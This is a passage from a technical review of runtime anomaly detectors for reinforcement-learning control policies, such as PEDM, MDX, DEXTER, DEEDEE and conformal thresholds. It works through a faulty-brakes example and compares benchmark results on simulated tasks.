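Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, founded the theory behind this formula. He judged a detector by its average delay when the change comes at the least favourable time and after the least favourable readings. He showed that CUSUM approaches the best possible delay as false alarms become ever rarer, according to *Beyond boundaries* (2024), a review of his work. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies the theory to false statements by language models, gives an intuitive explanation of the limit. Each reading after the change supplies D units of evidence on average, and a detector must collect ln(mean steps between false alarms) units before it can raise an alarm.

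For 3.6 million steps between false alarms, the logarithm is 15.1. A shift of one standard deviation has a divergence of 0.5, so the delay is about 30 steps, or 3 seconds at ten readings a second. The table gives the delays for four sizes of shift, with the same reading rate and limit on false alarms. The formula is less accurate for the larger shifts, where the alarm comes after only a few steps.

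| Shift (standard deviations) | D | CUSUM delay | Distance at a steady 50 km/h | Average wait with a single-reading threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.125 | 121 steps (12 s) | 168 m | 8 hours |
| 1 | 0.5 | 30 steps (3 s) | 42 m | 53 minutes |
| 2 | 2 | 8 steps (0.8 s) | 10 m | 74 seconds |
| 3 | 4.5 | 3 steps (0.3 s) | 5 m | 4 seconds |

With the pedestrian 40 metres ahead, the detector had 1.7 seconds, or 17 steps, to raise an alarm. If the failed sensor shifts the monitored signal by two standard deviations, CUSUM is usually in time. If the shift is only one standard deviation, CUSUM is too slow. The developer can reduce its average delay to 17 steps only by accepting a false alarm about every eight minutes (e⁸·⁵ is roughly 4,900 steps), and roughly half of the alarms would still come after the deadline.

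Better signals help more than a looser threshold. Halving the noise doubles the shift in standard deviations and cuts the delay to a quarter. A developer can also set two thresholds, with the lower one only easing the car off the accelerator, because an alarm every eight minutes is more bearable if it slows the car slightly than if it stops the car.

Faulty brakes shift the residual only while the car is braking, so the delay also depends on when the car brakes. In a hard stop from 50 km/h, a CUSUM alarm after 3 seconds comes when the car has covered 26 metres, although it should have stopped in 14. The detector does better if it keeps its total from one stop to the next. In gentle braking at 2 metres per second squared, the same fault shifts the residual by only 0.1 metres per second, and a CUSUM tuned to that shift needs about 37 seconds of braking, which a few ordinary stops provide. Bald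 tyres are harder to catch this way because they grip well enough for gentle braking, so the first evidence may come in the first emergency.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The calculation assumes that the developer knows f₁, the distribution after the fault, which is impossible for a fault nobody has thought of. Xie and colleagues describe a version of CUSUM that considers a family of possible faults and uses whichever fits the recent readings best. This version generally has no simple running total, so it has to recompute the fit over past readings at each step. Designers usually limit it to a recent window to reduce the computation.

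The formula also treats readings as independent. Xie and colleagues extend it to dependent readings by replacing each probability with the probability given all earlier readings. Suppose, for example, that each normal residual equals half the previous one plus fresh noise, with the same overall spread as before. A shift of one standard deviation then gives only a third as much evidence per step, and the delay rises from 3 seconds to 9.

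Both problems make the trade-off worse for the developer without changing its basic form. Real detectors add further losses. In tests by Mittag and colleagues, the detector that ranked anomalies best used the highest normal score as its threshold, but it took an average of 272 steps out of a possible 334 to raise an alarm.

### Alarms about things that matter

A detector could meet the demands for both early and accurate alarms and still be useless in traffic. *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection* (2026) defines the mean time to a false alarm on the assumption that no change occurs, so an alarm about a harmless change doesn't count as false. If a detector averages one false alarm per 100 hours by this definition, but also raises an alarm whenever the car meets something new but harmless, and this happens three times an hour, passengers will be interrupted needlessly 300 times in 100 hours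 by alarms that don't count as false.

Third, alarms must therefore be relevant to harm. Haider and colleagues tested this by counting an alarm as correct only if it came while the fallback could still prevent a critical drop. Under this criterion, a detector with an average AUROC of 0.90 for noticing disturbances caught 65% of the preventable drops in time, with a false-positive rate of 81%.

Developers can make CUSUM respond mainly to relevant changes through their choice of f₁. Brakes that are 5% weak add only 0.7 metres to the stopping distance from 50 km/h and shift the residual by a tenth of a standard deviation. In a CUSUM tuned for half-strength brakes, each reading then contributes 0.1 − 0.5 = −0.4 on average, so the total keeps falling back to zero and alarms stay rare. Brakes that work better than predicted push the total down even faster. A detector that reacts to any departure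 from normal would eventually raise an alarm in both cases.

This works for brakes because an engineer can convert a residual into metres of stopping distance. Nobody has a similar conversion for camera images, where a new billboard may change more pixels than a child stepping off the kerb.

### What a detector's report must contain

Mittag and colleagues propose a reporting standard that covers some of the items below, including the test conditions and the comparison with normal driving. The safety figures follow from the arithmetic above.

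- The fallback, and the last moment at which it still prevents harm in each test.
- The share of preventable harmful events in which the alarm came before that moment. Complete misses count as failures.
- The mean time between false alarms, in hours of normal driving, together with how many hours the developer tested and whether a cluster of alarms counts as one.
- The threshold and how the developer chose it. The same threshold must produce both the timely alarms and the false-alarm figure.
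- The number of alarms about harmless novelty, counted separately.
- The number of decisions per second. A delay of 50 steps is 5 seconds at ten steps a second and half a second at a hundred.
- The type, size and starting time of each anomaly, and whether the tester introduced it while the policy was driving or edited it into a recording afterwards.
- Scores from undisturbed driving at the same points in the trip. Some scores rise towards the end of an episode anyway, and one detector tested by Mittag and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.81 on episodes that contained no anomaly at all.

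## How the detectors work and what their guarantees prove

A detector can detect a fault only if the fault changes the inputs to its score. Some detectors compute the score from a single state, others from a state together with the action and its result, and others from about a second of driving.

Suppose the brakes in the earlier example of a braking policy with four settings overheat on a long descent and lose 40% of their force. Full braking now slows the car at 5.9 metres per second squared instead of 9.8, the same as medium braking with cool brakes. The policy's five-step state does not include the brake command, so a full stop with hot brakes produces the same fifteen numbers as an ordinary stop at medium strength. No single state is new, and only the response to the command is wrong, because the car loses 0.59 metres per second in a tenth of a second when it should lose 0.98.

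### Comparing a prediction with what happened

The most direct approach is to predict the next state and compare it with the one that follows. Haider, Roscher and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning Agents with Probabilistic Dynamics Models*, call their version PEDM, for probabilistic ensemble dynamics model. They let the finished policy drive in normal conditions and record every state, action and next state. Five neural networks then learn to predict the next state from the state and the action. Each network outputs a mean μ and a variance σ² for every number in the next state, and training minimises

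½ log σ² + (s′ − μ)² / 2σ²,

where s′ is the value that actually followed. The second term punishes errors, but less so where the network has predicted a large variance. The first term stops the network from predicting a large variance everywhere. Each network starts from different random parameters and trains on its own random resample of the recordings, so the five differ most where data were scarce.

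While the policy drives, PEDM draws 200 possible next states from each network, 1,000 in all, and computes the squared error of each against the observed next state. It predicts only one step ahead because learned models become unreliable over several steps. In one example, most of the 1,000 errors rise sharply as soon as an outside force starts acting on a simulated robot arm.

The detector still has to turn 1,000 errors into one score, and Haider and colleagues call this choice nontrivial. Mittag and colleagues take the smallest:

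score = min ‖s′ − ŝ‖², over all sampled predictions ŝ.

For the hot brakes, the result depends on how noisy the car's speed normally is. If speed is the only quantity considered, and the networks predict a loss of 0.98 metres per second with a standard deviation of 0.05, the 1,000 samples reach about 0.16 to either side. The observed loss of 0.59 lies well outside that range, and the score rises from practically zero to about 0.05. With a standard deviation of 0.35, the noise level assumed earlier for the CUSUM calculation, the samples reach more than 1 metre per second to either side. One of them almost certainly lands within a few thousandths of 0.59, so taking the minimum keeps the score at practically zero and hides the fault. When the state has several noisy quantities, one sample is less likely to match them all by chance, so taking the minimum hides less of the fault.

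Averaging the errors would still reveal the fault, since the average rises from about 0.25 to 0.40 in the noisy case. But it would also give a high score on any rough road, where the networks have correctly learned to predict a wide spread.

### Distance from familiar states

A cheaper detector asks only how far the present state is from those recorded in normal driving. Ordinary distance is a poor measure because quantities vary on different scales and vary together. Mahalanobis distance corrects for both. For a vector x, with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ estimated from normal data, its square is

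(x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ).

Suppose x contains the commanded deceleration and the measured one, each in standard deviations from its mean, and the two have a correlation of 0.9. When both are one standard deviation above average, the squared distance is 1.05. When the commanded deceleration is one standard deviation above average and the measured one is one below, the squared distance is 20, although neither deceleration is unusual by itself.

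*A Distance-Based Anomaly Detection Framework for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang et al., 2024) applies this idea to the policy's own network in a detector called MDX. An earlier version appeared as *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021). The vector x is the output of the network's second-to-last layer, which the last layer uses to choose an action. MDX groups the recorded states by the action the policy chose, fits a Gaussian distribution to each group, and scores a new state by its distance to the nearest group. The braking policy would have four groups.

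If the features are Gaussian, the squared distance follows a chi-squared distribution, which gives a threshold without further data. With two features, only 1% of normal points have a squared distance above 9.2. Real features can be far from Gaussian, for instance because many networks set negative values to zero. MDX also has a robust variant, in which a few odd recordings have little effect on the estimates of centre and spread.

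A detector that monitors the policy's features can catch a dead sensor or a dirty lens, provided the features change. The features keep only what helped the policy choose actions, so a new billboard that leaves them unchanged raises no false alarm. This is dangerous if an overturned lorry produces the same features as an empty road, because the detector will miss it.

MDX gives a stop with hot brakes the same score as an ordinary medium stop, because the policy's network receives the same fifteen numbers in both cases. The score can change only in the last metres, when the car is closer to the pedestrian at that speed than in any recording. This limitation comes from the choice of x rather than from the formula. Mittag and colleagues also allow x to be a whole transition, meaning the state, the action and the next state together. A detector that uses transitions responds to hot brakes, as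 the command and response in the example above show, but its performance is limited by how well one ellipse can describe all normal transitions.

### A second of driving at a time

Some faults show up only across a sequence of transitions, each of which is plausible on its own. Nasvytis and colleagues built tests in which the noise values were independent at first and then became correlated with earlier values, while the size of the noise stayed the same. Each one-step error looks the same as before the change, and PEDM scored close to chance in most of these tests.

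Their own detector, DEXTER, splits the series of values for each number in the state into ten-step windows and runs tsfresh, a standard software library, on every window. According to *DEEDEE*, the library returns 794 features per window, including the minimum, median, number of peaks and correlation between successive values. The braking policy's state has fifteen numbers, so DEXTER computes 11,910 features from 150 values at every step.

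An isolation forest turns the features into a score. The algorithm builds many random trees. Each tree takes a sample of normal windows, picks a feature and a cut-off at random, splits the sample in two, and repeats this until the windows stand alone. An odd window ends up alone after few splits because few others resemble it. If h is the average number of splits for a window and c the typical number for a sample of that size, the usual score is

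2^(−h/c).

With samples of 256 windows, c is about 10. A window that needs 12 splits scores 0.44, and one that needs 4 scores 0.76. Training requires no anomalous examples.

DEXTER grows a separate forest for each number in the state and averages their scores. If one of the fifteen numbers scores 0.76 and the others 0.44, the average is 0.46, so a fault in one sensor barely changes the result. Separate forests also cannot detect an unusual combination of normal values. Suppose a developer adds the brake command as a sixteenth number, and hot brakes slow the car only moderately under full braking. One forest scores the window of brake commands as normal, another scores the window of speeds as normal, and no forest receives both. Nasvytis and colleagues list features that span several dimensions as future work.

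*DEEDEE* keeps the windows and forests but reduces the 794 features to two. (Its abstract describes the two a little differently from its algorithm, which is what follows.) The first is the mean of the window. The second measures how close the last value x_w is to the other nine:

k = s · exp(−d/σ²), with d = Σ (x_w − x_i)².

The constant s is 1.5, and the developer tunes σ on 100 extra episodes. *DEEDEE* justifies the choice by arguing that faults mostly change either the level of a signal or its short-term shape. Training DEEDEE on 45 episodes of 100 steps took 2.2 seconds, compared with 20 minutes for DEXTER on the same graphics card.

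In ten steps of full braking, d is 274 with cool brakes and 99 with hot brakes. Ten steps of medium braking also give 99. At σ² = 100, k is 0.10 for full braking with cool brakes and 0.56 for the other two cases. The mean speed is also within the normal range. DEEDEE therefore misses the fault if medium braking was common in the recordings, and flags it if the policy nearly always brakes fully. In longer manoeuvres DEEDEE may still detect the weak brakes, because a car that follows traffic will brake for longer and get closer to the vehicle ahead than before, and window features respond to such patterns.

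### Disagreement among networks

PEDM's five networks can also produce a score without waiting for the outcome. Mittag and colleagues use the variance of their predictions:

score = (1/M) Σ ‖ŝ_m − s̄‖²,

where ŝ_m is the prediction of network m and s̄ the average over all M networks. For a familiar stop, five networks might predict losses of 0.97, 0.98, 0.98, 0.98 and 0.99 metres per second, and the variance is 0.00004. At 200 km/h, far outside their training, they might predict 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.3 and 1.6, with a variance of 0.18.

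This formula does not use the observed next state. When the brakes are hot, the networks still receive a familiar state and command, so they all predict that the car will lose 0.98 at each step. The car loses only 0.59, but the score stays low. Disagreement measures whether the training data cover the situation, not whether the car responds to the command as predicted.

Ensemble disagreement can flag a risky action before the car takes it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) applies this to robots that act on camera images. A trained network, called a world model, predicts the consequences of a proposed action in a compressed representation of the images. A safety filter overrides the action if the predicted outcome is unsafe or the ensemble disagrees too much about it.

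The variance has a defect that their score avoids. Suppose two networks predict losses of 0.9 and 1.1. If each also predicts a standard deviation of 0.5, they practically agree that the outcome is noisy. If each predicts 0.01, they contradict each other. The variance of the two means is 0.01 either way. Seo and colleagues instead take the entropy of all the predicted distributions mixed together and subtract the average entropy of the individual ones:

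u = H(mixture) − average H(single network).

Entropy measures how spread out a distribution is. H is the Rényi version, which has an exact formula for the mixture of Gaussians. Noise that all the networks predict cancels out, and only their disagreement remains.

A test with a simple simulated car shows why the action has to be part of the score. The world model learned from 1,000 trips that never entered a forbidden zone. When it predicted the result of driving into unknown territory, it sometimes produced a familiar scene, as if the car had teleported back to safety. A filter that scored only the likelihood of the predicted state flagged 56% of the unsafe states. Adding the action to the same kind of score raised this to 87%, and the entropy score reached 95%. Plain variance reached 97% but rejected 12% of safe states, compared with 7% for the entropy score.

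### Rebuilding the input

An autoencoder is a pair of networks. The encoder f squeezes an input x into fewer numbers, and the decoder g tries to rebuild x from them. Developers train both on normal data and use the error of the copy as the score:

score = ‖x − g(f(x))‖².

Because the encoding is smaller than the input, the networks have to rely on regularities in normal data, and they reconstruct inputs that break those regularities poorly. Suppose x contains the commanded and the measured deceleration, which are equal in normal driving. The encoder can then store both as a single number, a position on the diagonal. Hot brakes give the pair (9.8, 5.9). The nearest point on the diagonal is (7.85, 7.85), so the score, which is the squared distance between the two points, is 7.6 instead of zero.

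An autoencoder trained on single states would give the fault a score of zero, since the states themselves are ordinary. The diagonal also extends without limit, so the pair (15, 15), a deceleration far beyond what the car has ever managed, lies on it and is reconstructed perfectly. This is a simple case of the weakness Mittag and colleagues identify in this family, that an autoencoder can reproduce some abnormal inputs too well.

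The table shows the same reasoning for a second fault, in which the measured distance to the pedestrian jumps by 20 metres and stays wrong.

| Detector | Hot brakes | Distance reading jumps by 20 metres |
|---|---|---|
| PEDM | Responds at every braking step if normal noise is small | Responds for up to 0.5 seconds |
| MDX | No response until the last metres | Can respond for 0.4 seconds, while the jump is in the state |
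| DEXTER, DEEDEE | No response if medium braking was common | Can respond for about a second |
| Ensemble disagreement | No response | Can respond for 0.4 seconds |
| Autoencoder, single states | No response | Can respond for 0.4 seconds |
| Autoencoder, whole transitions | Responds at every braking step | Can respond for 0.5 seconds |

Every score in the right-hand column returns to normal soon after the jump, because a pedestrian 20 metres further away is an ordinary sight. But the distance reading is still wrong, and a car that resumes normal driving whenever the score drops will rely on it. An alarm therefore has to stay on until something else confirms that the sensor works.

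### Setting a threshold with conformal calibration

MDX's chi-squared threshold depends on the shape of the distribution, but Zhang et al. also describe a distribution-free version that uses conformal calibration. The developer collects scores from normal driving data not used in training and sorts them from lowest to highest. With n scores and an acceptable false-alarm rate α, the threshold is the score at position (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up.

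Take nine normal scores:

0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 1.4.

For α = 20%, the position is 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the threshold is 0.9. If a tenth normal score arrives and the ten scores are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable, the new score is equally likely to take any rank from first (smallest) to tenth (largest). It exceeds 0.9 only if it ranks ninth or tenth, which has a probability of 2 in 10. This probability doesn't depend on how the scores are distributed or how good the detector is. The earlier calculation of how much driving a strict threshold needs used the highest normal score as the threshold, which is the special case α = 1/(n + 1).

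The calculation uses no anomalous scores, so it gives no upper limit on the number of missed anomalies. With the same nine normal scores and the same threshold of 0.9, the detector would always catch a fault that scores above 2 and always miss one that scores around 0.5, as hot brakes might in a detector that looks only at states.

### A guarantee of detection that isn't one

Prashant and colleagues claim that their detector guarantees a true-positive rate, the share of anomalies it catches. It combines prediction, reconstruction and conformal calibration, and is meant to cover both poorly explored states and changed environments.

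The detector consists of five conditional variational autoencoders (CVAEs). A CVAE is an autoencoder with two additions. It receives a label alongside the input, and its encoder outputs a Gaussian distribution over the compressed code instead of a single code. Here the label is the current state and the input is the next state, so each CVAE learns to rebuild the next states that normally follow a given state. The procedure has three stages:

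1. The finished policy acts in the training environment, and the five CVAEs, which start from different random parameters, learn from each transition.
2. The policy acts for another M steps in the same environment. The detector records five reconstruction errors per step and sorts all 5M of them.
3. In use, the detector computes five errors for each transition and compares them with the error at position δ × 5M in the sorted list. It raises an alarm only if none of the five is below that value.

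The CVAEs do not receive the action, which does no harm if the policy always picks the same action in the same state. But if the policy sometimes picks full braking and sometimes medium braking in the same state, a car with hot brakes produces a pair of states that looks normal.

According to Prashant and colleagues, the threshold guarantees that the detector catches a share 1 − δ of anomalies. If a developer sets δ to 0.05 to catch 95% of them, only 5% of normal errors fall below the threshold. With a single CVAE, the detector would then raise an alarm in 95% of normal steps. It would also catch 95% of anomalies, provided anomalous errors are at least as large as normal ones overall, but so would a device that raised alarms at random 95% of the time. If the developer instead sets δ to 0.95 to get few false alarms, the guaranteed detection rate drops to 5%.

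The confusion may come from a change in the sign of the score. In the paper's introduction to conformal prediction, a high score means that an observation agrees with the training data, and a fraction 1 − δ of normal observations passes. In the detection algorithm, the score is an error, so a low score means agreement, and only a fraction δ passes. Neither version uses any anomalous transitions.

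The paper concedes that a high true-positive rate brings a high false-positive rate, and offers the five CVAEs as a remedy, because all five must flag a transition before the alarm goes off. This rule does reduce false alarms, but with δ at 0.05, between 75% and 95% of normal steps still raise one, depending on how closely the five errors agree. The rule also lowers the detection rate, because all five must flag an anomaly too, so a 95% detection rate no longer follows even with the assumption about larger errors.

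The detector may still score well despite this. Prashant and colleagues tested it on four simulated tasks: landing a spacecraft, walking on four legs, swinging up a pendulum and balancing a pole on a cart. Each test used 1,000 episodes in the unchanged environment, 500 with random disturbances to the actions and 500 with altered physical parameters, such as gravity or mass. The table gives AUROC averaged over the two kinds of altered environment.

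| Task | CVAE detector | PEDM | DEXTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lander | 0.762 | 0.648 | 0.657 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.814 | 0.799 | 0.671 |
| Pendulum | 0.733 | 0.706 | 0.697 |
| Pole on a cart | 0.747 | 0.691 | 0.706 |

The CVAE detector leads in every row. The paper reports a 17% improvement for the lander, but this is relative to PEDM. The improvement over DEXTER, the stronger baseline there, is 16%. When only the actions were randomly disturbed, DEXTER did better in three of the four tasks. AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so these results cannot confirm a guarantee about one.

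One of the tests closely resembles the hot brakes. It multiplied the force of a four-legged robot's joints by a random factor between 0.5 and 1.5 and changed nothing else, so the limbs responded more weakly or more strongly to the same command. The CVAE detector scored 0.860 and PEDM 0.853, even though some of the factors must have been so close to 1 that the change was hardly noticeable. DEXTER scored 0.512, which is about chance. Two detectors that measure how much a network's answers vary when random parts of it are switched off, a method related to ensemble disagreement, scored 0.376 and 0.641. These results fit the analysis of the formulas, since only CVAE and PEDM compare each state with the one before it. The ranking is not universal. On the pole-balancing task, Nasvytis and colleagues found that DEXTER did better than PEDM when the change in force was small.

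### Steps from the same trip are not separate evidence

Even the limit on false alarms requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint distribution. Scores from consecutive moments of driving do not meet this condition, because the steps of a manoeuvre such as braking follow a particular order.

Suppose that one trip in ten crosses cobblestones, which push every score from that trip above all scores from smooth roads. If a developer records five trips of 500 steps, there is a 59% chance that none of them crosses cobblestones. In that case, a threshold set from the 2,500 scores to give a false-alarm rate of one in 1,000 would raise an alarm at every step of a cobbled trip, so the actual rate over all trips would be at least one in ten. The scores amount to only five pieces of evidence, one per trip, and five trips support no limit on the false-alarm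 rate below 1/(5 + 1), or 17%.

Prashant and colleagues calibrate on consecutive steps without addressing this problem. Seo and colleagues address it by treating each trajectory, a complete run of the robot, as one item. They reduce each normal trajectory to a single number, a level of disagreement that all but a small share of its steps stay below, and then apply conformal calibration to these numbers.

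With 19 normal trips, for instance, a developer could record the score that 95% of each trip's steps stay below, and use the 18th smallest of these 19 scores as the threshold. If the next trip comes from the same distribution, the probability is at least 90% that no more than 5% of its steps exceed the threshold. This guarantee is still weak for a car, because it allows three minutes of false alarms in an hour-long trip. A stricter version uses each trip's highest score instead, and needs at least 99 recorded trips to ensure that at most one normal trip in 100 contains a false alarm.

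DEXTER's alarm rule, which adds up scores with CUSUM, also takes its threshold from whole episodes. It finds the highest total in each normal episode and chooses a level that 1% of the episodes exceed. However, the procedure as printed by Nasvytis and colleagues lets the total fall below zero during calibration but resets it to zero in use. Totals are therefore higher in use than in calibration, and more than 1% of normal episodes will raise an alarm. The rule also subtracts only the average normal score at each step, so the total has no tendency to fall during normal driving, and a threshold set on short episodes will be crossed within an hour on the road.

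Seo and colleagues' guarantee only limits false alarms on normal data. They call it a "component-level" assurance, which covers the detector inside the world model and not the safety of the robot. In 1,000 simulated attempts to pull the middle block from a stack of three without toppling the top one, the robot still failed in 20% of attempts with the calibrated filter, compared with 30% with a filter that ignored disagreement and 41% without a filter.

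They go beyond the guarantee when they write that a transition above the threshold can be reliably classified as out-of-distribution because normal transitions rarely exceed it. If anomalies are even rarer than normal transitions above the threshold, most alarms will be false. The guarantee also assumes that new trajectories resemble the recorded ones, but a filter that overrides actions changes where the robot goes. The method further assumes that no unknown disturbance occurs during operation, which excludes problems such as hot brakes.

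A guarantee about missed faults requires recordings of the fault. A developer could weaken the brakes to 60% on a test track, record 99 stops, note the highest score in each, and set the alarm threshold at the lowest of the 99. By the same argument about ranks, the detector would miss a further stop of this kind with a probability of at most 1 in 100. The guarantee covers only similar stops with brakes at 60%, not brakes at 80% or a smeared lens. The detector can also meet this guarantee and still raise too many false alarms to be usable. If it scores states alone, a stop with hot brakes gets the same scores as an ordinary medium stop, so a threshold low enough to catch the fault will raise an alarm in nearly every medium stop.

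## Experiments on small simulated control tasks

The formulas suggest which faults each detector can catch, and researchers have checked this mostly on small simulated tasks, such as balancing a pole or landing a spacecraft. A simulator can repeat an episode exactly, so a tester can add a fault to one of two otherwise identical runs and attribute any difference between them to the fault. Road tests do not allow this because traffic and light never repeat exactly.

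These tasks are much simpler than driving. The detector receives a few exact numbers instead of camera images, and most of the tasks involve no other moving agents. The tester also chooses the type, size and frequency of the faults, so a detector's average performance on them does not predict how well it would perform on the mix of faults in a real car.

The first benchmarks of this kind date from 2021. As *DEEDEE* recounts, Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro changed the gravity in two balancing tasks and corrupted the images of the video game Pong. Danesh and Fern introduced sensor shutdowns, drift and calibration loss, as well as wind and changes to the controlled body. Later work has added subtler faults and stricter comparisons.

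### Nine faults in a lunar landing

Mittag and colleagues built OOD-RL-Bench, a program that injects faults into episodes and scores detectors on those episodes. They demonstrated it on LunarLander, a task in which a policy lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. The state consists of eight numbers for position, velocity, tilt, rotation and whether each leg is touching the ground. They trained one policy until it landed reliably, froze it, and fitted eight detectors to 30 undisturbed episodes. They then tested the detectors on nine faults, using 20 episodes per fault and starting the fault at step 166 of 500.

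Five of the nine faults were edits made to a recording after the flight, so the policy never received the altered readings and flew normally. The other four acted during the flight and changed where the craft went.

| Fault | Injected into | Best AUROC | Average delay of that detector (steps) | Shortest average delay of any detector (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise on all readings | Recording | 0.999 (time-series features) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
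| Readings drop to zero at random | Recording | 0.998 (time-series features) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Recording | 0.999 (time-series features) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Sudden shift of all readings | Recording | 0.997 (density) | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Delayed readings | Recording | 0.697 (PEDM) | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Engine command sticks | Flight | 0.919 (density) | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| All movements enlarged | Flight | 0.927 (PEDM) | 297.3 | 26.9 |
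| Movements enlarged only while the main engine fires | Flight | 0.636 (PEDM) | 334.0 | 145.9 |
| Movements enlarged gradually | Flight | 0.869 (PEDM) | 326.1 | 81.3 |

The time-series detector, which is related to DEXTER, summarises a window of recent steps and measures how unusual the summary is. The density detector gives a high score to any state with few similar states in the normal recordings.

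The near-perfect scores in the first four rows come from crude faults. Shuffled readings, for example, make the craft appear to jump across the sky at every step. Detection in flight also depends on the size of the fault. PEDM's AUROC is 0.927 when a fault makes every change in the state 2.2 times as large. When the factor is only 1.15, the AUROC falls to 0.608 and the FPR95 rises from 17% to 70%. A car's brakes usually wear gradually, so the result for the smaller fault is more relevant to them.

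### Comparing with an undisturbed flight

AUROC requires a set of normal scores. Scores from before the fault are a poor choice because they come from the start of the flight, when the craft is always in the air, while later it is usually standing on the ground. If they were used, a detector whose score rises during every episode, with or without a fault, would appear to detect every fault.

Mittag and colleagues measure this effect with a null baseline. They take undisturbed episodes, pretend that a fault began at step 166, and compute AUROC as usual. A detector that responds only to faults should score about 0.5. However, the Lyapunov divergence detector, which measures how fast a flight diverges from the most similar recorded flight, scored 0.812, and five others scored between 0.64 and 0.68.

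To remove the effect, they fly each episode again from the same random seed without the fault, then compare the faulty and clean flights' scores at each matching step after the fault began. With these matched clean runs, the Lyapunov detector's average AUROC drops from 0.901 to 0.539, close to chance. PEDM's drops from 0.935 to 0.874 and is still the highest.

The runs are matched by time step, so their states can differ. After a fault in flight, the healthy craft may have landed by step 300 while the faulty one is still in the air, and any detector that can tell flying from standing will then separate the two. Mittag and colleagues deliberately include such consequences of a fault. These consequences explain why the density detector does best when an engine command sticks, even though it does not use the command, because it responds to the unusual places where the craft ends up.

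### High scores and late alarms

PEDM had the highest average AUROC but took an average of 271.9 steps, out of a possible 334, to raise an alarm. The time-series detector had an average AUROC of 0.839 and took only 49.2 steps. Much of the difference in delay comes from the thresholds, because PEDM's score had to exceed the highest normal score, while most of the other detectors' scores had to exceed only a high percentile of normal scores.

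The shorter delay is hard to interpret without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, which the paper's tables do not give. A detector can have a short delay because it raises alarms often. For example, CUSUM had the shortest average delay, 145.9 steps, when movements were enlarged only while the main engine fired. But its AUROC for this fault was 0.470, slightly worse than guessing, so it probably raises similar alarms in healthy flights. At thresholds that catch 95% of anomalous steps, PEDM and the time-series detector both flag about 38% of clean steps.

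Two faults, delayed readings and the main-engine fault, were hard for every detector. Delayed readings are difficult because each one is a genuine state from a few steps earlier, so only its mismatch with the current command reveals the fault. The main-engine fault resembles hot brakes, since the craft responds wrongly to one command and normally to the others.

Part of the low AUROC for the main-engine fault may come from how the benchmark labels the data. It counts every step after the onset as anomalous, including steps when the engine is off and the craft responds normally. Suppose that the engine fires in a share p of the steps. A detector that gives all of those steps higher scores than any normal step, and can only guess on the rest, has an AUROC of

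p + (1 − p)/2 = 0.5 + p/2.

If p is 27%, this comes to 0.635, almost exactly PEDM's result. For a car that brakes a tenth of the time, even a perfect detector of brake faults would score only 0.55 by this method. However, the labels do not explain why PEDM raised no alarm in any of the 20 episodes. None of its scores after the onset exceeded the highest normal score.

### Whether the alarm could have prevented harm

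The lander tests measure detection, but not whether an alarm would have come early enough to prevent a crash. Haider and colleagues tested this with their robot arm. They changed the box in one of five ways: doubling each dimension, making it twenty times heavier, replacing it with a ball, placing it near the edge of the table, or making it slide at 0.25 metres per second. They compared PEDM with a nearest-neighbour detector, which measures the distance to the closest recorded state, and with a recurrent network that predicts several steps ahead. The three were practically equal on the usual measure, AUROC, with averages of 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89.

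Because the simulated arm is deterministic, the replays described earlier could show how late the arm could be frozen and still prevent a drop. The limit was about 10 steps before the drop when the box started near the edge, and about 20 steps before it when the box was sliding. Freezing the arm could prevent 151 of the 198 critical drops. Most of the others involved the sliding box, probably because a frozen arm cannot stop a box that moves by itself.

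The table shows how PEDM performed with the threshold set so that 99% of normal steps fall below it. The counts in the last two columns are calculated from the percentages that Haider and colleagues report.

| Change to the box | AUROC | Critical drops | Preventable | Alarm in time | Alarm in episodes without a critical drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as large | 0.99 | 52 | 51 | 51 | 47 of 48 |
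| Twenty times heavier | 0.78 | 30 | 30 | 13 | 39 of 70 |
| Replaced by a ball | 0.98 | 36 | 32 | 29 | 63 of 64 |
| Near the table's edge | 0.77 | 12 | 11 | 9 | 46 of 88 |
| Sliding | 0.98 | 68 | 27 | 20 | 32 of 32 |

The 65% of drops caught in time and the 81% false-positive rate mentioned earlier are PEDM's averages over these five changes. The 65% appears to be a share of all critical drops, including those that freezing the arm could not have prevented, because only then do the published percentages correspond to whole numbers of episodes. PEDM caught 122 of the 151 preventable drops (81%).

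The false positives all come from altered episodes in which the arm did not drop the box dangerously. PEDM interrupted 227 of these 302 episodes, or 75%. This rate measures how often PEDM raises an alarm when a change is harmless, not how often it would raise one in normal operation. Freezing the arm at the start of a random 75% of all episodes would have prevented about 75% of the preventable drops, provided that an early stop works as well as a late one. PEDM's 81% is only slightly better. PEDM detects changes to the box well, but its alarms do little to predict whether the arm will drop it.

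PEDM missed 29 preventable drops, 17 of them with the heavy box. The detectors receive only positions and movements, so they cannot pick up the extra weight until the arm handles the box, and by then it may be too late to prevent a drop. The nearest-neighbour detector, which looks only at single states, caught 3 of the 30 drops with the heavy box. It caught all 11 preventable drops when the box started near the table's edge, where the state itself is unusual.

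### When only the pattern of the noise changes

In the tests by Nasvytis and colleagues where the noise becomes correlated over time, the readings are noisy from the start and the policy has learned to cope with that noise. In a car, for example, a distance sensor's errors could begin to persist when they used to cancel out within a second.

DEXTER had the highest AUROC in 17 of 18 tests with noisy observations and in 11 of 12 tests where the noise acted on the state. In the pole-balancing task with noisy observations, DEXTER combined with CUSUM raised an alarm after 13 to 23 steps, while PEDM combined with CUSUM took 79 to 199 steps.

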